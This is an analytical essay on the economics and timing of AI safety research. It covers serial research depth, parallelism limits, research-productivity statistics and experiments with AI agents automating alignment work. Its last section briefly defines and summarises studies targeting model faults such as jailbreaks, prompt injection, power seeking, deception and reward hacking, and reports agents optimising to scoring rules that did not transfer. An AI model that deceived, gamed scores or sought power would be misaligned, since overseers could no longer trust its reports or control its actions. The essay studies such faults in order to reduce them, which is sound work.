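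The patent record suggests that such improvements did not keep up between 1975 and 1999, since inventors were training for longer and specializing more narrowly. Teams helped them cope, but in Benjamin Jones's model an inventor with narrower knowledge still has fewer good ideas, even though the model assumes that forming a team costs nothing. Real teams also bear the coordination costs that Trammell described.

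AI assistants might do better, because a newcomer can ask one about a neighbouring field instead of studying it for a year or recruiting a specialist. *This Time Is Different* (2026) offers some early support. It covers 4.8 million papers from 1950 to 2024 that study or use AI, and links generative AI to smaller teams than older kinds of AI, which may be a reversal of the long trend towards bigger teams and narrower experts. But the study found its papers by searching titles and abstracts for technical terms, which misses researchers who used ChatGPT without mentioning it there and includes papers about ChatGPT itself. Only 16,674 of its 113,450 papers on generative AI concerned ready-made tools. Most of the rest dealt with the underlying algorithms, so they are weak evidence on whether a biologist with a chatbot needs fewer colleagues.

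Fourie cites a different 2026 study that associates AI with larger teams. In his own test, he followed 2,279 lead researchers and some 36,000 preprints through December 2025. He expected AI to change team sizes more in work done on computers than in laboratory or field work, but he detected no difference. It may have been too early to see one. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026, only 20% regularly used coding agents, and the surge in use had begun in late December.

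Team size is an awkward test of the burden of knowledge, because a team could grow either because people need more specialists or because the laboratory can afford more projects. In Fourie's model, cheaper execution lets a laboratory take on more work, which can enlarge the team at first. The team shrinks only once AI does nearly all the tasks it can learn to do, but the cost of research falls throughout.

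A third large study looked at careers. James Evans, who co-wrote the work on crowded fields, led a team that analysed more than 41 million papers from the past 40 years. Physics World reported that researchers who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and that junior adopters were more likely to become established scientists. However, more capable or better-funded people may have been the first to adopt it, and for most of those 40 years "AI" meant methods for analysing data, not an assistant that could explain a field to a newcomer. Chemistry World's *AI research tools benefit individual scientists but may slow scientific progress* reported that using these tools may narrow research to the areas richest in data. AI could then make the next result cheaper in those areas but do little for the problems that hold a field back.

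These studies count papers, authors and promotions. A more direct test would measure how long newcomers take to produce their first useful result, with and without AI help, and repeat this as the literature grows. Even if AI help shortened that time, it might not relieve the shortage of people with judgement. Fourie notes that if junior researchers learn judgement by doing the work that AI takes over, automation could leave a field with fewer people able to lead it.

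## The case that research needs time which money cannot buy

The judgement that Fourie's laboratory leaders supply takes years to learn, and higher salaries don't shorten that time. On a third view of research, such delays are the main difficulty. When work on a result begins matters more than how much it costs, because some results have to wait for others, and a funder who starts too late can't catch up however much they spend.

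The philosopher Toby Ord raised this point in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project about when to work on reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He compared deep research to building a skyscraper and argued that if avoiding a risk takes a long chain of new research, some of that research should start early.

Ord discussed several reasons for doing work earlier or later, and serial depth was the one he was least certain of. He thought it obvious that nobody should save all their research labour for the last possible year. But he didn't know how many years ahead to start, or whether the gain from starting early would outweigh the risk of working on the wrong problem. The business examples he knew of had a time scale of a couple of years at most.

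The length of the longest chain determines how late a funder can start. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. If the longest chain takes two years, a funder who trusted that date could have waited until 2038. If it takes 25 years, the funder had to start by 2015, the year after the essay came out.

### Four pieces of 25 years

Soares used the longer figure in his 2022 essay, which responded to AI researchers who admit that their work makes AI more capable but say it helps alignment even more. In his example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces, with different people working on different pieces at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that can also run in parallel, but each takes at least 25 years.

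Forty people could do the whole job in 25 years. Four of them would take the long pieces, and the other 36 would each complete five of the 180 short ones. Adding more people would not finish the job any sooner.

If AGI is due in 26 years, the long pieces, which need 25, have one year to spare. Suppose some piece of research gets all 900 parallel person-years done but brings AGI forward by two years, leaving only 24 years for the long pieces. When AGI arrives, the field has done 996 of the 1,000 person-years, and in Soares's example that is a fatal failure. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a field that reached 99.6% of its target would have almost the same chance of success as one that reached all of it, because a single number for the research stock can't show which four person-years are missing.

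Losing two years stops the long pieces from finishing in time only for some AGI dates, though. If AGI were due in 40 years, they would still finish in time, and if it were due in 20, they would fail anyway. Nobody knows the date, so a fairer version of the example would use, say, a 3% chance of AGI arriving each year if it hasn't already. The long pieces then have a 46.7% chance of finishing in time. Bringing every possible date forward by two years cuts this to 43.9%. That is a serious loss, but a funder might accept it in return for a large enough gain elsewhere.

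### The general limit

Computer scientists have a formula for this kind of limit, which they call Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl of IBM defended the single fast processor against enthusiasts for linking many together in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967). If P is the share of a job that processors can divide among themselves and N is the number of processors, the job runs faster by a factor of

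S(N) = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/N)

As N grows, P/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − P), the limit given in the course notes *Moore's Law*. A job that is 90% divisible can therefore never run more than ten times as fast.

In Soares's example, the four long pieces can overlap, so only 25 of the 1,000 person-years have to be serial. P is therefore 0.975, and the greatest possible speedup is 40, which would cut the time from 1,000 years for one worker to 25 years. Applying the tenfold speedup would wrongly give 100 years, because it counts only 900 of the person-years as parallel.

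| People | Years in Soares's example | Years by Amdahl's formula, P = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 122.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 73.8 |
| 40 | 25 | 49.4 |
| 400 | 25 | 27.4 |
| 4,000 | 25 | 25.2 |

The columns differ because, in Amdahl's formula, all the other processors sit idle while one does the serial part. Researchers can work on the short pieces during that time, so they reach the limit with far fewer people. A larger workforce can also take on a larger problem, such as studying ten times as many AI models. Its total output will then keep growing, but the long pieces will not finish any sooner.

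### What it costs to hurry

Brooks's law, from Fred Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project from people who are already busy with it, and a bigger team has more to coordinate. Doubling a team from ten people to twenty raises the number of pairs who might need to talk to each other from 45 to 190.

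Suppose a team of ten has four months of work left. The manager hires ten more people, who produce nothing for three months and take up half of the original team's time while they learn. After three months, the team has done 15 of the remaining 40 person-months. Twenty people finish the other 25 in about five weeks, so the project ends about a week later than it would have without the new hires. But if the project had a year of work left, the same hiring would cut the time to a little over eight months. Brooks's law applies to hiring late in a project, so it is no reason for a funder to avoid hiring early.

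*Familiar Metric Management*, a page by QSM, a firm that sells software estimation tools, credits Brooks with the insight that time and effort trade off. In QSM's equation, effort multiplied by the fourth power of development time is constant for software of a given size. Finishing in half the time therefore takes 16 times the effort, and monthly spending rises 32-fold because that effort is spread over half as many months. In Cook and Corlouer's terms, this is an η of 0.2, within the range Cook guessed for safety research. However, QSM's equation is a vendor's rule for software, and like Cook and Corlouer's equation, it sets no minimum time.

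Haste is also expensive when researchers can list many approaches but don't know which will work, a situation the economist Scherer (1966) studied in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*. Thomas Edison, for example, is said to have tested 1,600 materials before he found a filament that met his requirements. Researchers who try approaches one at a time can stop at the first success, while trying them all at once gets the answer sooner but means paying for every attempt.

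In one of Scherer's examples, a project has ten possible approaches, each with a 20% chance of success, so the chance that at least one works is 89%. The table shows the results if each approach takes a year and costs $1 million, and the project ends when one succeeds or all ten have failed.

| Approaches tried each year | Longest possible time | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4.5 years | $4.5 million |
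| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | $5.0 million |
| 5 | 2 years | 1.3 years | $6.6 million |
| 10 | 1 year | 1 year | $10 million |

Saving the first two years, on average, cost about $500,000, while saving the last four months cost more than $3 million. Scherer found this pattern under a wide range of assumptions, and concluded that the more a success is worth per year, the more approaches one should try at once. But his model leaves out one benefit of going slowly, as he acknowledged when he relaxed its assumptions. Each failure may help researchers choose or improve the next approach, but not if they try every approach in the first year.

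This was a model. Measurements are much harder to get because firms rarely develop the same product twice at different speeds. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971), in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, analysed 29 product innovations and compared how long each took with its most profitable duration, which they had to work out from managers' estimates. Teece, in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977), studied twenty projects to build factories abroad with US technology and found that faster completion cost more. Haste raised costs more where nobody had yet used the technology commercially, so it may be especially expensive to rush research, where nearly everything is new.

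A larger and more recent study suggests the opposite. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, estimated the cost of speed for 459 oil and gas investment projects between 1997 and 2010. In about 88% of them, the firm could have finished sooner and spent less. On average, going a month faster would have saved $6.3 million per project. Only 12% faced a trade-off between speed and cost. Oil and gas projects differ from mathematical research, but the finding is a reason for caution about historical evidence, because a project that took ten years might have been possible in five.

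Learning may be harder to rush than construction. Srikanth, Anand and Stan (2021), in *The origins of time compression diseconomies*, found that UK fertility clinics that built up experience faster had lower success rates, and that the difference was greater for clinics that mainly treated complex cases. The speeds weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between the clinics could explain some of this. Still, the finding fits the idea that people need time to absorb the lessons of their cases, as researchers do with the results in their field.

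### Why theory might be the slow part

Soares expects the long pieces to be theoretical. He thinks researchers still lack the right concepts for minds and for optimisation (roughly, how a system steers towards a goal), and he doubts that a large group of people can supply them. He gives the examples of Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, each of which he thinks needed someone to withdraw for a few years and rebuild the ideas of a field.

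A handful of years is much less than 25, but the longer figure makes more sense with his other argument, about generations. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, fields often grow up around concepts that are subtly wrong. New researchers trained in the flawed framework learn enough to see what is still confusing, and some are young enough to find a different way of looking at it. If alignment needs three such rounds, he thinks it would be very hard to fit them into five years, however many people joined.

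Studying how a model behaves looks parallel to Soares, because many people can observe it at once and record different things. If researchers also had good tools for seeing inside an artificial mind, enough of them working together could understand how it thinks. Soares doubts that they will get such tools in time, but he could imagine this work using up most of the human effort in alignment.

That is why Soares rejects the plan to wait until AGI is close before doing most of the work. Its supporters expect the danger to attract money and talented people once everyone can see it. Soares doubts this, but says that even if they are right, the newcomers will add researcher-years when the field has only a few calendar years left.

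### Four replies

Engineers have worked much faster in wartime, and Scherer's model suggests they did so by trying several approaches at once, which a government can pay for when success is valuable enough. The US Polaris missile programme tried various ways to steer the rocket's thrust, and several proved acceptable. Soares's historical cases all come from mathematics and physics, which may be unusually serial. His defenders answer that alignment researchers, unlike the missile engineers, don't yet know even in principle what they have to build.

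The cases from physics also have two possible explanations. General relativity may have taken years because each step depended on the one before, or because few people were trying and most ideas fail. More money can't remove the first kind of delay, but it can remove much of the second by paying for more attempts. We can't tell which kind it was from the history of one success. Trammell, who takes serial limits seriously, thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of having them work in parallel.

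Another reply is that some work is serial but nobody can identify it in advance. For example, finding a good way to interpret a new type of model may take a chain of discoveries, even though interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models, seems easy to divide among many people. Some of those discoveries may require studying a more capable model, in which case advancing AI would use up calendar time but also move the serial work forward. It is also uncertain which parts of capabilities research are serial. If AGI depends on a few serial insights that are still missing, research that adds only to the parallel part of building it may not make it arrive any sooner.

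The theory may also be unnecessary. Researchers might develop practical methods that keep AI systems safe up to a certain level of ability, then extend those methods, perhaps with the systems' help, before anyone builds more capable systems. This only works if developers wait for the extended methods. Soares expects a handful of years at most once early AGI exists, so he has little reason to count on developers waiting.

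The simplest objection is that Soares made up the lengths of the pieces of research. He called his example a toy model, and said that even 25 years felt fast to him for the kind of progress he had in mind. But if the four long pieces took five years each, and the total stayed at 1,000 person-years, 200 people could finish everything in five years. Bringing AGI forward from 26 years to 24 would then do no harm, as long as someone hired them in time. The whole disagreement depends on how long the long pieces take, which nobody has measured, and the best evidence that they take a long time is an interpretation of how a few famous theories were developed.

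### Starting early with few people

Suppose Soares's numbers are right and a person-year costs $300,000. The four researchers on the long pieces cost $1.2 million a year and have to start almost at once. The 900 parallel person-years can wait until year 20, when 180 more people join for five years and the bill rises to about $55 million a year. The funder spends $300 million in all, but only 8% of it in the first twenty years, so most of the money can earn interest until then. Hiring the first four people two years late would do as much damage as AGI arriving two years earlier.

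Serial depth is therefore a reason to start early, but not in itself a reason to spend a lot. Ord did not separate it from another reason for starting early, the diminishing returns from having many people work at once. If η is 0.3, a funder who spends ten years' budget in a single year gets only about two years' progress. These diminishing returns are a good reason to spread spending out, but they apply to all the work, whereas serial depth applies only to the longest chains.

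The early work gets more expensive if the funder can't tell who will succeed. If each attempt at a long piece has a 10% chance of working, the funder needs 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of completing that piece. Trying them one after another would save money in Scherer's model, but each attempt takes 25 years and the deadline is in 26, so they have to run at the same time. Making 22 attempts at each of the four pieces would take 88 people and about $26 million a year, with only a 66% chance of completing all four. Over 25 years this would cost $660 million, more than twice as much as all the parallel work, unless the funder could spot the failures early.

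The attempts also have to differ from one another. Scherer observed that when one organisation pursues several approaches at once, the approaches all tend to follow the line its leaders favour. If a field is held back by subtly wrong concepts, 22 researchers who learned those concepts from the same teachers may amount to only two or three distinct attempts.

A funder who expects AGI within ten years is already too late to start research that needs 25 years. Money spent on it would be wasted unless AGI arrives later or the research finishes sooner than expected. The closer AGI seems, the more such a funder should favour work that can finish in the time left, even if longer theoretical work would have been the better choice fifteen years earlier.

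## What measurements of other fields show

Soares had to make up his figure of 25 years because nobody has measured how long that kind of research takes. Economists have better records for some other fields and have used them to measure how the cost of research changes over time. One well-known study finds that research has become much less productive almost everywhere, while a review of many other studies finds that existing knowledge greatly helps new research. These findings seem to conflict partly because the studies differ in what they count as a unit of progress.

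### Growth per researcher

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues tested an assumption behind many models of economic growth, that a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant percentage growth rate. They define research productivity as yearly percentage growth divided by research effort. If 100 researchers once raised crop yields by 2% a year and it now takes 400 to do the same, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

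Dividing research spending by the average pay of graduates measures research effort as the number of researchers the money could hire. As wages rise, a foundation has to pay them, so its costs rise faster than this measure of effort.

An earlier working paper with the same title, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), reports these cases among others:

| Case | What counts as progress | Research effort | Research productivity |
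|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | Percentage growth in productivity | Rose 23-fold | Fell 41-fold |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Percentage growth in transistors per chip | Rose 18-fold | Fell 18-fold |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | Percentage growth in yield | Rose 23-fold | Fell 52-fold |
| Corn, with crop protection | Percentage growth in yield | Rose 5-fold | Fell 12-fold |
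| Cotton, with crop protection | Percentage growth in yield | Rose 1.7-fold | Rose 1.7-fold |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | Number approved each year | Rose 9-fold | Fell 5-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | Rose 16-fold | Fell 23-fold |

Productivity in the first row means total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amount of labour and equipment does not explain. In the last row, effort is the number of publications about clinical trials.

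The chip result depends on whose research one includes. Narrower and broader definitions of the industry give falls of 8-fold to 26-fold. Intel's figures alone give a 347-fold fall, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so most of that fall reflects the company's own growth. Measuring AI safety research by following today's largest teams back to their first years would similarly confuse the growth of those teams with the growth of the field.

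The medical figures are closer to what a safety funder wants to know, because they count drugs and years of life instead of percentages. The years of life saved per publication about a cancer trial rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s. In 1985 each publication was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 that figure had fallen to just over one. Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas may get easier to find before they get harder, at least in some areas.

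### Two averages from many studies

A meta-regression tests which features of earlier studies explain why their estimates differ. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) does this for φ, the economists' counterpart of α, and finds an average below one but close to it. Any φ above zero means that the next unit of knowledge costs less than the last, so this seems to be good evidence that costs fall.

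In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (2020), the same economists, Sequeira and Neves, found an average of only about 0.2 for λ, the effect of doing more research at once. At that value, doubling the resources for research would speed it up by about 15%. They also found some evidence of publication bias, the tendency for some results to be published more easily than others, which makes the average less reliable.

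Both averages combine studies that use very different data. Some compare countries and others compare regions within them. Some measure existing knowledge by the stock of patents, while others use crude substitutes such as population. Estimates of φ tend to be higher when a study counts knowledge from abroad, and lower when it covers only rich economies, uses regional data or measures knowledge by something other than patents. Estimates of λ tend to be higher when a study measures research by the labour that goes into it, and lower when it uses population instead or covers only rich countries.

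The estimate of φ from patents may be too high. A country that grants many patents this year probably granted many last year too, because of its size, its industries and its patent law. The stock of old patents would then predict new ones well even if inventors learned nothing from them. Good studies adjust for these differences, but the adjustment may be incomplete.

The meta-analysis *What do we know about R&D spillovers and productivity?* measures how much firms, industries and countries gain from research that others do. It also found less than expected, with an average gain that was positive but smaller than most narrative reviews report. Among studies with enough data to detect such an effect reliably, the gain was too small to matter in practice, although it was large among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Like φ, these gains depend on knowledge passing from one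 researcher to another, but they are not an estimate of φ, which measures how much past research helps later research.

Economists have mostly asked whether φ is less than one, because the answer decides between two theories of growth. Neves and Sequeira (2017) explain in *The Production of Knowledge* that research subsidies have important effects on growth under one theory but are ineffective in the long run under the other. A safety funder cares whether φ is above or below zero, and studies designed to test whether it is less than one may not settle that.

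### Counting percentages or counting transistors

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, growing by a factor of about three million. If a chip had 1,000 transistors in 1971 and three billion in 2014, adding 1% meant adding ten transistors in 1971 and 30 million in 2014. That 1% took 18 times as much research in 2014 but added three million times as many transistors, so the research needed for each added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000.

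So chip research became much more expensive per percentage point but much cheaper per transistor. Bloom and colleagues chose the first measure by defining an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, and they admit that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" *Equitable Growth's Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, objects to using this measure as the benchmark.

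It is easy to convert one measure into the other. Bloom and colleagues summarise each case with an exponent, β (beta), in the equation

(dA/dt)/A = c · A^(−β) · S

Here A is the level of the technology, S is research effort and c is a constant. The left-hand side is percentage growth, so research productivity falls by about β percent whenever A rises by 1%. For chips, it fell by 7% a year while transistor counts grew by 35%, which makes β 7/35, or 0.2. Multiplying both sides by A gives

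dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · S

This is Jones's equation with λ = 1 and φ = 1 − β, so each further unit costs more than the last only when β is above one. For chips, φ is 0.8, well within the range where the cost falls.

Converting from percentages to absolute units changes the results much less for the other cases. Crop yields only about doubled between 1960 and 2015, so corn's 52-fold fall in research productivity is still more than 20-fold when measured in bushels. The economy's total factor productivity grew by about 1.5% a year, roughly tripling over the period, but research productivity in absolute units still fell about 14-fold. With a β of 3.4, the economy's φ is −2.4, which is steeper than any value in the range Cook guessed for α.

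### Crowding or depletion

The economy's −2.4 is still far below an average close to one. Much of the remaining gap comes from λ. Bloom and colleagues set λ to one because dividing by wages already gives less weight to less talented researchers, a gradual expansion should cause less duplication than a sudden one, and economists don't agree on another value. They also point out that a lower λ would change the size of the fall but not its direction. That is true of research productivity as they define it, but a lower λ can change the sign of φ.

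New drugs show why. Research effort rose ninefold and productivity fell fivefold, so the number of approvals rose about 1.8-fold. If λ is one, nine times the effort should have brought nine times the drugs, and depletion of the easy targets has to explain the shortfall. But if λ is 0.2, ninefold effort should have raised approvals by only about 1.55 times. The actual rise was bigger than that, which would mean that accumulated knowledge had helped slightly. Both readings fit the same two numbers. (The second is a little flattering, since 2014 was an unusually good year for approvals.)

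Repeating the calculation with lower values of λ, and taking Bloom and colleagues' growth figures as given, changes φ as follows:

| Case | φ if λ = 1 | φ if λ = 0.75 | φ if λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| US economy | −2.4 | −1.7 | −0.1 |
| Soybeans, seed research only | −5.3 | −3.6 | 0.1 |
| Corn, seed research only | −6.2 | −4.8 | −1.6 |

With λ at 0.2, the meta-regression's average, research costs are roughly constant for the economy, fall slightly for soybeans and still rise for corn. The values in the last column range from −1.6 to 0.96, close to Cook's 90% range of −1.5 to 1 for α. Four cases can't confirm his guess, but they suggest a range this wide was reasonable.

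The same difficulty arises in any field where effort and results both grow steadily, because a low λ with a high φ then fits the record as well as a high λ with a low φ. Telling them apart requires a sharp change in effort, such as a sudden cut in funding, while the stock of knowledge stays about the same. The difference matters to funders because spreading work over more years reduces crowding but not depletion.

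Estimates of β can also depend on how pay is measured and where a field's boundaries are drawn. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019), which accompanies the published paper, repeats the calculations with other measures of pay, because the average graduate may have become less talented as more people went to college. The economy's β dropped to 2.5 or 2.6, while the β for chips stayed at 0.2. In the same tables, β is about 6.3 for corn seed research but about 1.5 for US agriculture as a whole, so someone studying only corn would think that costs were rising far faster than someone studying all of farming would.

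### Software and AI

Estimates for software are closer to AI safety in subject, but they have the same weakness. Researchers usually report the returns to research effort, r, which is λ divided by β. r is easier to measure than either exponent alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that under steady growth, r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

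Even those two growth rates are uncertain. For AI, the usual measure of the technology is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train a system of the same ability. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of its growth from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold a year when all sources of improvement are included. Staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. If research effort grew 2.5-fold a year, r could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.5. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish what they spend on people, on computing for experiments and on running AI systems that do research, since they found no data on the last of these.

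*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the widest of the three 90% intervals runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The averages over the three areas are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which puts φ at −0.01. The cost of each unit of efficiency would then be almost exactly constant.

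But a λ of 1.40 is strange, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while the meta-regression's average implies 1.15 times. One possible reason is that computing power grew quickly over the same years. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains attributed to software research may have depended on more computing power, which would make r too high. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area. This misses contributors from neighbouring fields, which could bias the estimates in either direction. Other omissions, such as improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, would make r too low.

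*GATE (2025)*, an economic model of AI automation, uses an r of 1.25, based on earlier estimates for software such as computer vision and chess programs. It sets λ to 0.4, which gives a β of 0.32 and a φ of 0.68, so costs fall steeply. It allows for roughly a tenfold uncertainty in β. With the same r, a λ of 1.40 would give a φ of −0.12, and costs would rise slightly. So even with a perfect estimate of r, a funder can't learn from r alone whether research is getting cheaper or more expensive.

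### What an old industry can show about a young field

The records for chips and crops start around 1970, when firms already knew what they were trying to improve and could measure it. AI safety may be at an earlier stage, more like cancer research before the mid-1980s, when its yield was still rising. The comparison is loose, since cancer research was already an old field by 1975. But cancer research does show that a field's costs can fall and then rise, which a single average exponent would hide.

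Figures for a whole economy are even harder to interpret, because they combine old industries, where most of the easy improvements may be gone, with new ones that barely existed a decade earlier. Some economists have argued that research productivity could be constant for each product while the number of products grows, which would make productivity for the whole economy seem to decline. Bloom and colleagues studied individual crops, diseases and firms partly to address this argument. They found declines in most cases, which is good evidence that the argument doesn't hold as a general rule.

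Their data also show how much individual firms vary. Research productivity rose at 22% of the 1,712 US companies they could follow across two decades, and at 12% of those followed across three. The sample included only listed companies that reported research spending, and left out any decade in which a firm's sales shrank, so it doesn't fairly represent young organisations. Still, it gives a rough idea of how often individual cases go against the general trend.

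Based on these studies, a funder can therefore reasonably start by assuming that steady percentage gains will take more and more research. The studies are much weaker evidence about whether α is negative for AI safety. Finding that out would require a record of the field's own effort and results, and someone would first have to decide what counts as a result.

### A unit for safety research

Safety research has no natural unit of progress comparable to the number of transistors on a chip or the amount of computing that AI developers save. The choice of unit can change whether the cost of research appears to rise or fall as results accumulate.

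Suppose an AI system will make an average of 1,024 dangerous errors over its lifetime. The errors are independent, and any one of them would cause a catastrophe. Researchers can halve the expected number of errors as many times as they like, for $10 million each time.

| Halving | Expected errors, before and after | Cost per error prevented | Chance of no catastrophe afterwards | Cost per percentage point gained |
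|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,024 to 512 | $20,000 | Almost 0% | Enormous |
| 8th | 8 to 4 | $2.5 million | 2% | $5.6 million |
| 9th | 4 to 2 | $5 million | 14% | $850,000 |
| 10th | 2 to 1 | $10 million | 37% | $430,000 |
| 11th | 1 to 0.5 | $20 million | 61% | $420,000 |
| 12th | 0.5 to 0.25 | $40 million | 78% | $580,000 |

Whether the same research programme gets cheaper or more expensive depends on how its progress is measured. Halving the number of errors costs the same each time, so the cost per error prevented doubles with each halving. The cost per percentage point added to the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls until the eleventh halving and rises after that.

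The last measure has the same S shape as Cook and Corlouer's success curve. If the funder measures research in halvings, α is zero and the funder needs the curve to account for how much each halving matters. A funder who measures research by the chance of success doesn't need the curve, because α already accounts for this and adding the curve would count it twice.

Nobody can observe the chance of success, so researchers will have to count something else, such as errors on a test. To use that count, a funder needs some idea of how many errors would remain in real use and how bad one of them would be. In the example, halving the errors eight times costs $80 million and prevents more than 99% of them, but still leaves a 98% chance of catastrophe.

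## How far safety research can be spread over many workers

When safety researchers can count errors on a test, they can already hand much of the work of reducing them to AI agents. A developer can copy an agent in moments, so a project doesn't have to recruit and train each extra worker. If enough copies could do in a month what a human field does in twenty years, a late start would matter much less, but whether they can depends heavily on the problem.

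### Agents working towards a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten common faults in language models:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief
- jailbreaks, where a trick gets the model to comply with a harmful request
- prompt injection, where the model follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing
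- power seeking
- deception under pressure
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole in a stated goal
- concealing uncertainty

For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small, openly available model. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, made by the AI company Anthropic. Four other agents first surveyed the existing methods. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it for the others to build on. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code beforehand and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

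Each fault had three to five tests. The program measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed on each test, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 0% of the gap on three tests would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%, so an agent couldn't score well by mastering a single test. A method also failed if it clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

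The agents raised the score for all ten faults. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a further test the agents never saw, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then gave 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, up to eight hours each to develop an idea for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding training chips, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

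Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the chosen method look better than it is. If all the methods were equally good and chance typically moved a score by three points, the one with the highest score would look about eight points better than it was. The sample may also have missed the strongest researchers, such as those at leading AI companies. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

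The experiment provides less evidence about the value of extra copies. Five agents tried about 150 methods in at most two days, so each made about 30 attempts, or one every hour and a half. Much of the speed therefore came from short experiments. Sharing results seemed to help too. In one run on sycophancy without the shared forum, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%, though a single run could differ that much by luck.

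In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to fix ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had raised the early version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. But the audit covered only those ten faults, so it can't show whether the early version had become nearly as safe as the released one in other ways.

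### Agents working on open questions

The same model did much worse when it had no score to raise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the two papers had spent months on the questions and were well placed to judge the agents' work. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for experiments.

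The agents did all the engineering without human help and wrote two complete papers. The original authors rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own but dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

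Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent, so doubling it would probably have achieved nothing more, which is an η near zero in Cook and Corlouer's terms.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The choice of model and software doesn't seem to explain the failure. Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same problems when they repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software. They plan to try newer models, which may do better.

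Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a case in between. The company gave agents an open safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, but people wrote the scoring rules. Methods were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so the agents' solution was very good by the scoring rules but less good for the problem people cared about.

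### Work that is hard to check

In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that some of this research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. He calls the easiest kind "number go up", where a method succeeds if it improves a measurement, as in Chen's experiment. Ordinary experimental science is the next easiest, because people who disagree about what a result means can usually run another experiment to find out. He puts a lot of alignment research in this second category.

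Conceptual research is harder because people can only think and argue about the questions. Carlsmith's examples from alignment include theories of agency, accounts of how AI might cause a disaster, and safety cases, which are arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use. Mathematicians also work mostly by thinking, but they have proofs, whereas philosophers and forecasters of the distant future have nothing comparable and continue to disagree.

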